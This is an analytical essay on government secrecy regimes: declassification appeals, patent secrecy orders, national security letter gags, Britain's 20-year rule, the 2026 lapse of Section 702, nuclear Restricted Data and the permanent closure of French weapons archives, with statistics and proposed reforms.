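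The order in which ISCAP decides appeals is hard to predict. It tries to resolve its oldest appeals but may favour a first-time requester, a question it hasn't considered before or a document that a frequent requester has marked as a priority. In August 2026 it released 38 documents from the files of a former FBI assistant director, in response to a fiscal 2008 appeal. The next month it marked the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks by releasing newly declassified records and ruling on two related appeals, from fiscal 2022 and 2023, as described in ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026).

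Requesters may also wait a long time and learn very little. In 2026 ISCAP upheld two refusals by the CIA to confirm or deny having the requested records. One requester had appealed in fiscal 2013 and so waited about 13 years for the decision.

### Why release rates do not measure overclassification

The 14 appeals that ISCAP decided in fiscal 2024 covered 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, together 79 percent of the documents, and upheld the classification of the other seven. But the documents released in full had only 140 pages, or 32 percent of the total, while the six released in part had 258. The published totals don't show how much of those 258 pages remained blacked out.

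From 1996 to 2019 the panel reviewed 3,168 documents and released 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part. Someone knew about each of these documents, thought it worth requesting and appealed after a refusal or a long silence, so we can't conclude from these rates that agencies have overclassified three-quarters of their secrets.

Appeals usually come from a few experienced researchers. LLRX examined 1,195 pending appeals and found that three people had filed 820 of them (69 percent). Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer and historian, had filed 424, Burr 269 and the author Peter Pesavento 127. LLRX's totals by agency and by year don't match its total by requester, but these three people's share is so large that the mismatch hardly affects the finding.

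Experienced requesters learn which documents are likely to be released. From 2015 to 2019, ISCAP released all or part of 227 of the 244 documents requested by Pesavento (93 percent), 70 of the 73 requested by another researcher, Michael Ravnitzky (96 percent), and 66 of the 95 requested by Burr (69 percent). The National Archives singled out these three because they had received the most documents, so they don't represent requesters in general. Still, the gap between Burr and Ravnitzky suggests that the choice of documents makes a big difference.

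The panel's own choices also affect the rate. It upheld agencies' decisions on 23 percent of the documents it reviewed in fiscal 2018 and 47 percent a year later. Better judgment by agencies probably doesn't explain such a large rise in one year. The panel decided only 24 appeals in fiscal 2019, so one or two large cases could have moved the figure considerably.

A reversal may also come so late that it is little evidence of whether the original refusal was right. In fiscal 2024, ISCAP responded to an appeal from fiscal 2014 by releasing a series of documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. They had been classified in full. More than 60 years of total secrecy was clearly too long, but ISCAP's decision doesn't show when the documents stopped being dangerous.

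To measure overclassification, an independent team would need to review a random sample of all classified documents, including those that nobody has requested. It would judge each document by the risk at the time of the review and record how much of the text still needed protection. ISOO's 2006 audit of withdrawn records did something similar for one group of documents. ISCAP's cases aren't a random sample because requesters choose them.

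The release rate does show that when experienced people contest a refusal, a panel of other officials has often judged that the agency withheld more than necessary. This is a good reason to allow appeals outside the agency, whatever the level of overclassification elsewhere.

### The August 2026 reform

On 17 August 2026, ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-05, which changes how ISCAP manages its docket and how agencies must use its decisions. More than half of the appeals had reached ISCAP because an agency missed the deadline for its first decision or for its decision on an appeal to the agency. The agency had never answered many of them.

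Under the notice, ISCAP periodically looks for appeals that an agency should already have answered and votes on whether to send them back to the agency, which it calls a remand. Its staff then have 30 days to notify the agency. From the notification, the agency gets another year if it missed the one-year deadline for its first decision, or another 180 days if it missed the 180-day deadline for an appeal.

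Suppose the Air Force never answers the historian's request, and the historian goes to ISCAP after a year. If the panel remands the case, the Air Force gets a second year, so the historian could wait two years for a first decision, plus however long the panel takes to vote. Going directly to ISCAP used to be a way around a slow agency, but now the request may end up back at the same agency.

There is a fair argument for remand, because the Air Force knows the memo better than ISCAP does and may release it without a dispute once someone reads it. The panel can then spend its time on real disagreements. LLRX had recommended giving agencies two years before requesters could go to ISCAP, because agencies rarely answer within one year and the unanswered requests overload the panel. Remand has much the same effect, although it requires a vote in each case.

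But agencies already had to keep working on requests after the requester went to ISCAP. The notice points this out, citing a 2013 ISOO notice, and adds only a second deadline and someone to track it. It specifies no penalty for missing the second deadline, and an agency with too few reviewers may start to treat the first as optional if it expects another year.

Remand alone also can't clear the docket. Returned cases stay on it, marked as back with the agency. Even if the agencies resolved 600 of them and nobody appealed again, ISCAP would still have about 600 appeals left, which would take 43 years at 14 decisions a year. In practice, some requesters would be refused and continue their appeals, so more would remain.

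The notice also sets deadlines meant to speed up the start of each appeal. ISCAP's staff must notify the agency and request the files within 30 days of receiving an appeal. The agency then has 60 days to send everything or explain what is missing and when it will arrive. This could help with the roughly 400 appeals that were waiting for records, provided someone follows up when an agency keeps promising a later date.

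### Making one decision settle many cases

The more promising change is to give ISCAP's decisions more weight as precedent. Burr complained in Unredacted that some agencies kept withholding the same kinds of information after losing at ISCAP. Roslyn Mazer, who chaired the panel in 1999, had expected its decisions to affect many thousands of documents beyond those it reviewed. But Obama's order only requires agencies to "consider" the decisions, which Burr thought was too weak.

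Under the notice, agencies must update their classification and declassification guides to reflect ISCAP's decisions, and apply those decisions when they classify information or review requests. They must also tell ISCAP about other pending appeals that a recent ruling might affect. Requesters can point out such connections too. A guide that sets a longer period of secrecy doesn't bind ISCAP in a later case.

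If ISCAP decided that the locations of certain bomber bases in 1988 no longer need protection, the Air Force would have to change its guide. Its reviewers could then release the same information in other documents without waiting for more appeals. ISOO plans to look for cases that could settle a whole category this way. Three people filed more than two-thirds of the pending appeals, so there may be many groups of related documents.

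The benefit depends on how general the rulings are. A ruling that a paragraph is harmless because a president described the same event in a speech may apply to very few other documents. LLRX also points out that ISCAP, unlike a court, doesn't publish opinions explaining its reasons. Readers can see which words the panel released but may not know why it considered them safe. ISOO has promised to give agencies more thorough instructions with each ruling. These would be most useful if they stated the reason in terms another reviewer could apply.

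Enforcement is another weak point. ISOO intends to ask agencies to confirm that they have changed their guides, and it will check this during inspections, but it inspects only a few agencies a year. An agency that resists could also argue that the notice goes further than the president's order, which requires it only to consider the panel's decisions. Putting the notice's stronger wording in the order would settle that argument.

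It is too early to judge the reform's results. ISCAP released 46 documents from three appeals on 31 August 2026, two weeks after ISOO issued the notice, but it probably decided those appeals before the reform. The panel normally waits 60 days between a decision and a release to give the agency time to appeal to the president. Better evidence would be the number of remanded cases that agencies answer on time, the share that return to ISCAP after a refusal, and the number of pending appeals that each new ruling resolves.

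Under Obama's order, information stays secret when an agency ignores an MDR request, but an agency that doesn't answer a referral of 25-year-old records in time loses the classification. Automatically releasing recent records that nobody has read would be dangerous, but the panel could set a final date, after which it would decide the case on whatever evidence it had. The panel can also report to the president any agency head who it believes is not cooperating fully, as the order already requires.

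## Secrecy orders and powers that lapse unless renewed

An appeal depends on an outsider who knows what to ask for. A renewal rule puts the burden on the officials who want secrecy, because each order expires on a set date unless they renew it. Automatic declassification at 25 years also ends secrecy unless officials act, but a renewal rule can require a new decision on each order every year.

A secrecy order and the power to issue such orders can expire separately. An order binds particular people, for example by forbidding an inventor to describe a device. When it expires, those people are free to speak, but officials can still issue orders to others. When the power expires, officials can't issue new orders, though existing ones may continue if the law says so. American and British law combine these two kinds of expiry in different ways.

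| Arrangement | What comes up for renewal | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders on American patent applications | Each order, every year | The agency that asked for it | The order ends, but the power to issue orders is permanent |
| Gag orders on companies that receive FBI demands for customer records | Each gag, at up to two points in an investigation | The FBI, or a court if the company objects | The gag should end at the review |
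| British government records over 20 years old | A department's permission to keep them | A minister, with advice from a council | The department must send them to the National Archives |
| Surveillance of foreigners under section 702 | The power, on a date in the statute, and court approvals every year | Congress for the power, a court for the approvals | The power ends, but existing approvals run to their own end dates |

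### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar people from disclosing inventions they made alone and with their own money, whereas the president's classification rules mostly don't cover private discoveries. The Act operates through the patent system, so the government screens only inventions for which somebody seeks a patent.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets a lower threshold for secrecy orders on inventions in which the government has a property interest. The head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner for Patents first decides whether publication might be detrimental and, if so, shows the application to the defence agencies, where everyone who reads it must sign a dated acknowledgement.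 One of those agencies must then conclude that publication "would" be detrimental. In both cases, the Commissioner must issue the order once an agency reports the required conclusion.

Secrecy orders come in three types, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). The mildest allows patent filings in certain foreign countries and wide use of the invention, but forbids disclosures that would be unlawful exports. The second requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified material, and the third covers all remaining cases. The office continues to examine the application but won't publish it or grant the patent while the order lasts. An inventor who wilfully breaks the order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, according to Sierra IP Law's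 *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

A secrecy order lasts at most a year unless it is renewed. The Commissioner must renew it for another year if the agency that requested it reports "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The statute doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the test is the same for each one.

In wartime, a secrecy order needs no annual renewal and lasts until a year after hostilities end. During a national emergency declared by the president, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The United States has had at least one declared emergency in force since 1979, so the rule, read literally, could suspend annual renewals indefinitely because of an unrelated crisis. The patent office's 2025 notice nevertheless describes one-year terms, with the applicant notified at each renewal.

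### Challenging an order or claiming compensation

An inventor who wants an order lifted must first petition the patent office. If the inventor argues that secrecy is now futile, the petition must give the supporting facts, including copies of any earlier publications that reveal the invention. The office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency rather than deciding it itself. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce only after a refusal, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allowed 60 days to do so. In the video *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent lawyer says that inventors can't ask a court to lift an order.

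Few people petition to have a secrecy order rescinded. More than 6,500 orders are in force, but the USPTO expects only about five such petitions a year, plus another 20 asking for permission to disclose something or for a change to the order. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions developed with government support, which may explain the low numbers. A defence contractor whose main customer is the Navy, for example, has little reason to fight it over secrecy.

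The inventor can also claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The right begins when the patent office says it would otherwise grant the patent. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

Winning compensation is hard because the order prevents the inventor from gathering evidence. To prove a loss, the inventor needs customers, investors or licensees who would have paid for the invention, but can't describe it to any of them. According to Sierra IP Law, a court accepted in *Constant v. United States* (1980) that lost financing, lost licences and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because the evidence of loss was too speculative. In *Hornback v. United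 States* (1994), a court ruled that inventors could not instead sue under the Constitution for a taking of property. Compensation could make agencies consider the cost of each renewal, but they can expect to pay little.

### How many orders survive a year

The number of orders that survive each year can be calculated from the patent office's annual figures, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and an earlier edition of the same table. The last column is calculated as if every order rescinded during a year was already in force when the year began. If some were new, slightly more of the old ones survived.

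| Fiscal year | In force at start | New | Rescinded | In force at end | Share surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,579 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 | 99.64% |
| 2017 | 5,680 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | 99.51% |
| 2018 | 5,784 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 98.67% |
| 2019 | 5,792 | 88 | 2 | 5,878 | 99.97% |
| 2020 | 5,878 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 99.86% |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 100% |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 99.90% |
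| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 99.55% |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 99.35% |
| 2025 | 6,471 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 99.54% |

The 2025 figures come from weaker sources. Hansen gives the total, and an unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, gives the total and the numbers of new and rescinded orders. These figures are consistent with the official 2024 total, since 6,471 orders plus 102 new ones minus 30 rescinded ones equals 6,543.

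Over the ten years, agencies gave up 238 orders, an average of about 0.4 percent of those in force each year. At that rate, half of today's orders would still be in force in about 170 years. Even if all 238 had been among the 5,579 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2015, 5,341 of those would still have been in force at the end of fiscal 2025, so at least 82 percent of current orders are more than ten years old.

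The totals also suggest that orders almost never lapse through inaction. Each year's closing figure equals the opening figure plus new orders minus rescissions, so if an agency ever let an order run out, the patent office must have counted it as a rescission. Automatic expiry is supposed to distinguish this design, but it has had almost no visible effect.

A high survival rate could mean that agencies renew orders without thinking, or that they chose inventions that stay sensitive for a long time, as parts of a nuclear weapon or a submarine might. Outsiders couldn't check, because the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) looked at the system. But agencies lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, two the next year and none in 2021, and the inventions themselves make it hard to explain such large changes. Agencies probably went through their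 old orders only in some years.

Secrecy orders can be lifted in bulk when the reason for secrecy plainly ends. After the Second World War, the patent office rescinded 6,575 wartime orders, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an online encyclopedia entry. This was about 28 times the number rescinded in the decade to 2025.

The figures are less informative about private inventors, who have the most to lose. The patent office separately counts "John Doe" orders, which agencies impose on private inventors. There were 94 from fiscal 2020 to 2025, or 12 percent of the 776 new orders, and the yearly number ranged from none to 29. None of the 356 new orders in 2024, a record year, was a John Doe order, and the Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356. The office doesn't count rescissions of John Doe orders separately, so outsiders can't tell whether private inventors get their orders lifted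 sooner.

### Gag orders on national security letters

The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records, such as the name on a phone account, from phone companies, banks and internet firms without a judge's approval. It can also forbid a company to reveal that it received a letter, if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

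These gags have no fixed term. In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress required the attorney general to adopt procedures for reviewing them at appropriate intervals. Under those procedures, the FBI reviews a gag three years after it opens a full investigation and when the investigation closes. At each review, the gag should end unless the FBI decides it still meets the legal test.

The timing of both reviews depends on the investigation rather than the gag. If the FBI opened an investigation in January 2024 and sent a letter in March 2025, the gag comes up for review in January 2027, the investigation's third anniversary. If the FBI sends another letter in February 2027, the new gag gets no review until the case closes, which can take many years in a counterintelligence case. Counting from the date of each gag, and repeating the review for as long as the gag lasts, would fix this.

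The company can also demand court review by telling the FBI that it objects. The government then has 30 days to ask a federal court for an order keeping the gag in place. The company doesn't have to sue, and a judge rather than the FBI makes the decision. A federal appeals court upheld this process in 2017 against a free speech challenge. The main weakness is that companies have little reason to object, because staying silent about one customer does a phone company almost no harm. The customer would care much more but doesn't know that the letter exists.

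The FBI had lifted about 750 gags, according to documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit and made public in 2019. That is 0.15 percent of the roughly half a million letters the FBI had issued since 2001. This figure understates how often a review frees a company to speak, because the review procedures did not cover investigations that had closed before they took effect. A fair measure would be the share of completed reviews in which the FBI lifts the gag.

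### The British 20-year rule

In Britain, a department must renew its permission to keep old records. Under the Public Records Act 1958, as amended, a department must transfer records selected for permanent preservation to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. Parliament cut the limit from 30 years to 20 in 2010, and the government phased in the change over a decade from 2013.

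A department that wants to keep a record for longer needs approval from the culture secretary, who is responsible for the National Archives. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, examines the request and advises the minister. This means the department has to persuade someone who did not create the secret, and the council can question a weak explanation. But the council only advises, and the minister belongs to the same government as the department.

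The rule also has a large gap, because a single ministerial approval covers records about intelligence and security, so departments don't have to justify keeping each one. A department can also ask for a record to stay closed after it reaches the National Archives, on grounds taken from freedom of information law. The council advises on these requests too.

A department can avoid the rule altogether by keeping files without asking for permission, as the Foreign Office did. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans who had been abused in British detention camps in the 1950s, it admitted to holding about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure government site. Two years later it disclosed a much larger store of old files, which it then put at 1.2 million and had not obtained permission to keep. To catch such cases, a regime of this kind needs an inventory of what each department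 holds and inspectors who can open the storerooms.

### When Congress let a surveillance power expire

The Invention Secrecy Act itself has no end date, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does. Although Section 702 concerns surveillance, it is a recent example of what happens when legislators don't renew a power. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time. More than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the information collected, according to government figures reported by Michigan Public (2026).

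Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal ran to April 2026, and Congress then extended it to 12 June. On 11 June the House voted down another extension, so the power lapsed for the first time, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted. EPIC, a privacy group, wanted reforms, but the immediate obstacle was Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats had opposed an extension since then, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

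Surveillance continued because the court had approved the government's procedures on 17 March 2026, and the law lets existing approvals and instructions to companies run to their own end dates. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, points out that this clause held up in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey an instruction issued under an earlier law that had expired and the court ordered it to comply. Congress later strengthened the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that companies keep their legal protection when they cooperate, and that the court can still punish those that refuse.

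Congress thus had nine months after the lapse to change its mind, but had not done so by 20 November 2026. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew the power before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms. Privacy advocates have long sought a warrant requirement. If nothing changes by 17 March 2027, the government will generally have to seek an order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

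The end date gave critics leverage they would not have had over a permanent statute, because supporters needed a majority to keep the power. It also let a dispute about one official determine, at least for a time, whether the whole programme continued. The executive may try to replace a lapsed power by other means. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

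Legislators were also deciding without some of the relevant information. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days, but ten days after the power expired, the government did not appear to have done so. A sunset clause works better if the law requires officials to publish an account of how they used the power a few months before the renewal vote.

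The clause on existing orders matters even more in a law on secrecy orders. If every order ended when the power lapsed, a failed renewal vote could release hundreds of dangerous documents overnight. If existing orders had no end dates of their own, the failed vote would release nothing. Section 702 avoids both problems because existing approvals can outlast the power, but each lasts no more than a year.

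### Whether renewal becomes routine

The invention figures support the main objection to renewal, which is that officials come to treat it as a formality. An official who ends an order may be blamed if someone misuses the invention, but is unlikely to be blamed for renewing it for another year. Renewing also takes little effort, because the official can copy last year's explanation.

Making a named person sign each renewal would help a little, because a reviewer could later ask that person for the reasons. But the patent system already requires a decision by the agency, with notice from its head or chief officer, and more than 99 percent of orders still stay in force in a typical year. Signing would help more if the signatory also had to write what has changed since the last renewal and what harm disclosure would do now. This wouldn't be expensive, since 6,543 renewals at an hour each would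 take about four full-time employees a year.

Raising the burden of proof over time deals with old secrets more directly. An agency might have to show only a plausible danger in the first few years, evidence of a specific danger after ten, and an exceptional case after 25. American declassification rules already become stricter in this way, and far fewer agencies hold exemptions at 75 years than at 50. Some of that drop may be because newer agencies have few secrets that old, so it isn't clear how much the stricter rules contributed. A rising standard does at least prevent an agency from reusing its first justification forever.

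A cap on renewals is the only one of these remedies that guarantees secrecy will end. But it could force the release of a weapon design that is still as dangerous as when the inventor filed it, and officials who foresee this will demand an exception or a long cap. The Kennedy assassination law had a cap with an exception, and two presidents used the exception to delay releases for more than seven years.

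There is better evidence for giving the decision to a different body. ISCAP, the declassification appeals panel, has often overruled agencies. Requesters chose those cases, so a panel reviewing patent secrecy orders would probably lift a smaller share. But even one in ten of the oldest orders would be more than 500, over twice as many as agencies rescinded in the past decade.

The difficulty is workload, since 5,341 old orders would take about 380 years at ISCAP's pace of 14 appeals a year. The new outside body would need its own technical staff, but it wouldn't have to review every order every year. Agencies could renew an order on their own for the first ten years, and after that the order would need the body's approval every five years. If each case took one reviewer a day, five reviewers could clear the existing backlog in about five years.

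The law would also have to say what happens to an order when the outside body misses its deadline. If the order continues, the agency gains from delay and the body can build up a backlog like ISCAP's. If the order ends, a weapon design could become public just because the body was short of staff. A single six-month extension, published with the number of orders affected, would give the body time to finish and let outsiders see that it had fallen behind.

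## Weapons information that is never released automatically

A patent secrecy order lapses unless an agency renews it, but under American law nuclear weapons information stays secret until an official decides that publishing it is safe. French law goes further and closes some weapons archives indefinitely. Both laws rest on the belief that the danger does not fade, because a bomb design that worked in 1950 will still work in 2050. The history of nuclear secrecy only partly supports that belief.

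### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

The approach comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All the project's atomic information was what Quist's *Security Classification of Information* calls "born classified". Officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until near the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some of the information.

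Unlike an ordinary secret, Restricted Data becomes secret without an official's decision and stays secret without an extension. The Energy Department's regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR part 1045, in the eCFR), requires officials to presume that new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the department's director of classification decides otherwise. Even weapon design concepts that agencies protect under the code 50X2-WMD reach a deadline at 75 years, but no date or event ever declassifies Restricted Data automatically.

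Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is also classified, and no one can publish it until officials decide to declassify it. It is information about the military use of nuclear weapons that the Energy and Defense Departments have agreed to protect in much the same way as ordinary secrets.

The Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires officials to keep Restricted Data under "continuous review" and declassify whatever they find can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". But the law sets no deadline for those findings.

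Congress briefly allowed an event-based release. In 1992 it let the president publish Restricted Data about the American stockpile if the United States and the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States agreed to release such data reciprocally. It repealed this power two years later. In 2013 it allowed officials to return weapon design information from the Formerly Restricted Data category to the stricter Restricted Data category.

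### The test for keeping or releasing it

The director of classification first checks that nobody is using secrecy for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of the law, avoiding embarrassment or restraining competition. Information that concerns only public health, worker safety or the physical environment can't be Restricted Data.

The director then consults two lists, which are only a starting point. One names six areas that are generally secret, including detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. The other names 14 areas that are generally open, including basic science, general descriptions of production processes, and the dates and locations of American nuclear tests. A radar's weaknesses may stop mattering when the navy retires it, but the department presumes that a detailed weapon design is secret "whether in the active stockpile or retired".

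Finally, the director weighs seven considerations:

- whether the information is already so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the system look foolish
- whether publication would help others to counter or endanger American weapons
- whether it would significantly help an adversary to develop nuclear weapons or produce material for them
- whether it would help terrorists
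- whether it would harm foreign relations
- whether it would benefit the public, including through discussion and economic growth
- whether it would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable

The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. The head of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security weighs the same considerations when deciding whether to declassify information, and makes that decision jointly with the Defense Department if the information is Formerly Restricted Data.

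This test is more generous in one respect than the one for ordinary secrets, because officials consider the public benefit in every decision about Restricted Data, not only in exceptional cases. But the regulation doesn't assign weights to the seven considerations or require officials to publish their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much the public benefit counted.

### How an outsider can propose declassification

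Suppose a historian believes that the output of a plant that closed in the 1960s no longer needs protection. The historian can write to the head of the safety and security office, describe the information and, if they wish, give reasons for releasing it.

Proposing declassification is easier in one way than requesting a mandatory declassification review (MDR), because the historian doesn't have to identify a document. It can also achieve more, because if the department agrees, it changes its classification guides, and reviewers can then release the same fact wherever it appears. Anyone may also propose a review of a whole collection or subject. But the regulation sets no deadline for answering a declassification proposal and provides no appeal against a refusal.

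The historian could request an MDR of a particular document instead, unless it is a weapon blueprint or similar technical document containing no ordinary classified information. The department reviews the document against its current guides. If it refuses the request, the historian can appeal to the head of the safety and security office, whose decision is final because ISCAP can't rule on Restricted Data.

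An appeal decided under the existing guides would normally fail if the guides themselves were the problem. The department must therefore consider during each appeal whether the withheld information might be suitable for declassification. If so, it must start a proposal to declassify it and tell the requester. Other regimes could copy this requirement, because it means a complaint about one page can lead to a review of the rule used to withhold it.

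People who already have access to the information can challenge its classification too. Their agency should reply within 60 days, and after 180 days without an answer they can go to the director of classification. The final decision again belongs to the head of the safety and security office. The Energy Department has the expertise to judge these cases, but it is also responsible for designing the weapons. Someone who wants an outside decision is better off using the Freedom of Information Act, which eventually lets them go to court.

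A presidential order of April 2025 directed energy regulators to make their rules expire unless renewed. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have set the regulation, part 1045, to expire five years after 13 July 2026. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

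If part 1045 ever expired in this way, the Atomic Energy Act would still make the information secret. But the expiry would remove the seven considerations, the ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment and the historian's right to submit a proposal. A sunset clause in a secrecy regime should end the secrecy and leave the safeguards in place.

### Restricted Data in private hands

The definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for private discoveries. A physicist who works out a nuclear weapon design at home, with no government money or documents, may have produced Restricted Data.

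Part 1045 limits this power by allowing only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but needn't reveal any details. This still leaves the physicist in some doubt, because the definition seems to cover the design as soon as it exists, while the regulation seems to require a decision by the secretary first.

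The department used this power in June 2001 on a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed the method with money from an American enrichment company. This appears to be the only publicly known case in which the government has classified privately generated information as Restricted Data.

Companies continued to develop the process under security controls after its classification, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in 2012. A permanent secret can therefore still have a practical use if its holders accept restrictions on who works with it. Outsiders could also learn from the public notice that the government had made some private work secret, whereas it does not announce individual patent secrecy orders. But the secretary does not have to reconsider the decision to classify after a year, as agencies must with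 a patent order.

The secret covered one process, and scientists in many countries had studied laser enrichment since the 1970s. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium four years earlier. They had used a different method, so the 2001 decision to keep the details of one good process secret may still have denied others an easier route.

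### The archives that France closes permanently

A French law of July 2008 permanently bars access to public archives that could spread information making it possible to design, manufacture, use or locate weapons of mass destruction. People may normally consult other public archives, with exceptions that last from 25 to 120 years. Since 2021, classified documents have also lost their classification automatically after 50 years, apart from exceptions such as some records on nuclear deterrence. Bruno Ricard, the director of the national archives, explained these rules under oath in January 2025 to a parliamentary inquiry into French nuclear testing (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête relative à la politique française d’expérimentation nucléaire*, 2025).

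| | Ordinary American secrets | Restricted Data | French weapons archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Information the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned | All data within the definition, including private work | Public archives |
| How secrecy starts | An official decides | The information comes into existence, though private work needs a written decision | The document contains dangerous information |
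| When secrecy ends automatically | On a date or event | Never | Never |
| Who can release it earlier | The agency or ISCAP | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for some subjects | The law provides no early access |

The original French bill would also have permanently closed documents that could endanger people named in them. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale replaced this with a 100-year limit, on the ground that permanent closure was a disproportionate restriction on access. It makes sense to treat these documents differently from weapons information, because a weapon design may still work after a century, when the people named in most of these documents will be dead.

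But the weapons clause also covers information that does go out of date. An attacker gains nothing from knowing where a warhead was in 1970 if the army emptied the site in 1990. Old locations can still matter to other people, such as residents of a town built near a dump of old chemical shells, who need to know where the shells are. *Open letter about a secret* (2008), by the environmental group Robin des Bois, warned that the clause would undermine rules on polluted sites and the treaty banning chemical weapons.

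Victims of nuclear tests have a similar complaint. France carried out 17 tests in the Algerian Sahara and 193 in Polynesia, according to ICAN France's *Essais nucléaires mettre fin à la double peine frappant les archives*. In a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member argued that permanent closure denied former workers and nearby residents a fair trial, because they couldn't obtain records of the tests' poor safety conditions. The government replied that France had obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. It conceded that tables of radioactivity measurements could be released, but said they were usually in documents containing much other information. That is a weak reason to close a whole document, because the sensitive passages can be blacked out.

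In *Amendement No 431*, Villani, Cariou and colleagues argued that the clause was too loosely worded and that officials interpreted it too broadly. They wanted the law to explicitly address documents on the health and environmental effects of nuclear weapons. Associations of historians and archivists objected on related grounds to a later bill, which let some records stay closed beyond 50 years with no maximum. They helped draft an amendment, also published by the Assemblée nationale, to define those records more precisely.

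A review that began in 2021 suggests that very few documents about the Polynesian tests need permanent closure. The defence ministry's historical service read every document in 840 boxes. It opened 398 boxes, with about 98,000 documents, to everyone and made the other 442 available by special permission. It permanently closed only 194 documents, or roughly one in a thousand if all the boxes hold about the same number. Archivists removed the 194 so that researchers could read the rest of the boxes, a step the head of the service described as unusual.

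These boxes come from the armed forces, who ran the test sites. The files of the military division of the French atomic energy commission, which designed the bombs, are probably more sensitive. Tematai Le Gayic, a member of parliament from Polynesia, complained that the commission emailed researchers a few documents without a general inventory. Without one, researchers can't ask for a particular file or judge how much the commission is holding back. According to the government's reply, in *Déclassification des archives relatives aux essais nucléaires français*, the division had put 342 documents online by May 2024 and declared 84 closed.

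The French government also offered security clearances to two representatives of Polynesia so that they could inspect the closed material. One of them, the education inspector Yvette Tommasini, accepted, and in November 2022 she saw every document she asked for, including permanently closed ones, at the two defence archives she visited. The other did not complete the application, which officials acknowledged was somewhat intrusive. An education inspector can't easily tell whether a technical drawing would help a bomb maker, but she could notice if officials had closed an ordinary medical report. Pairing someone like her with an independent weapons scientist would make the inspection stronger.

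### The hydrogen bomb article

The American government's best-known attempt to stop publication of Restricted Data failed within months. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had relied on published material, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government still argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing it.

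The judge did not think a reader could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He held that this possible harm outweighed the magazine's interest in publishing at once. The decision was therefore about time, since a few years' delay might be worth having even if other countries could work out the principle for themselves.

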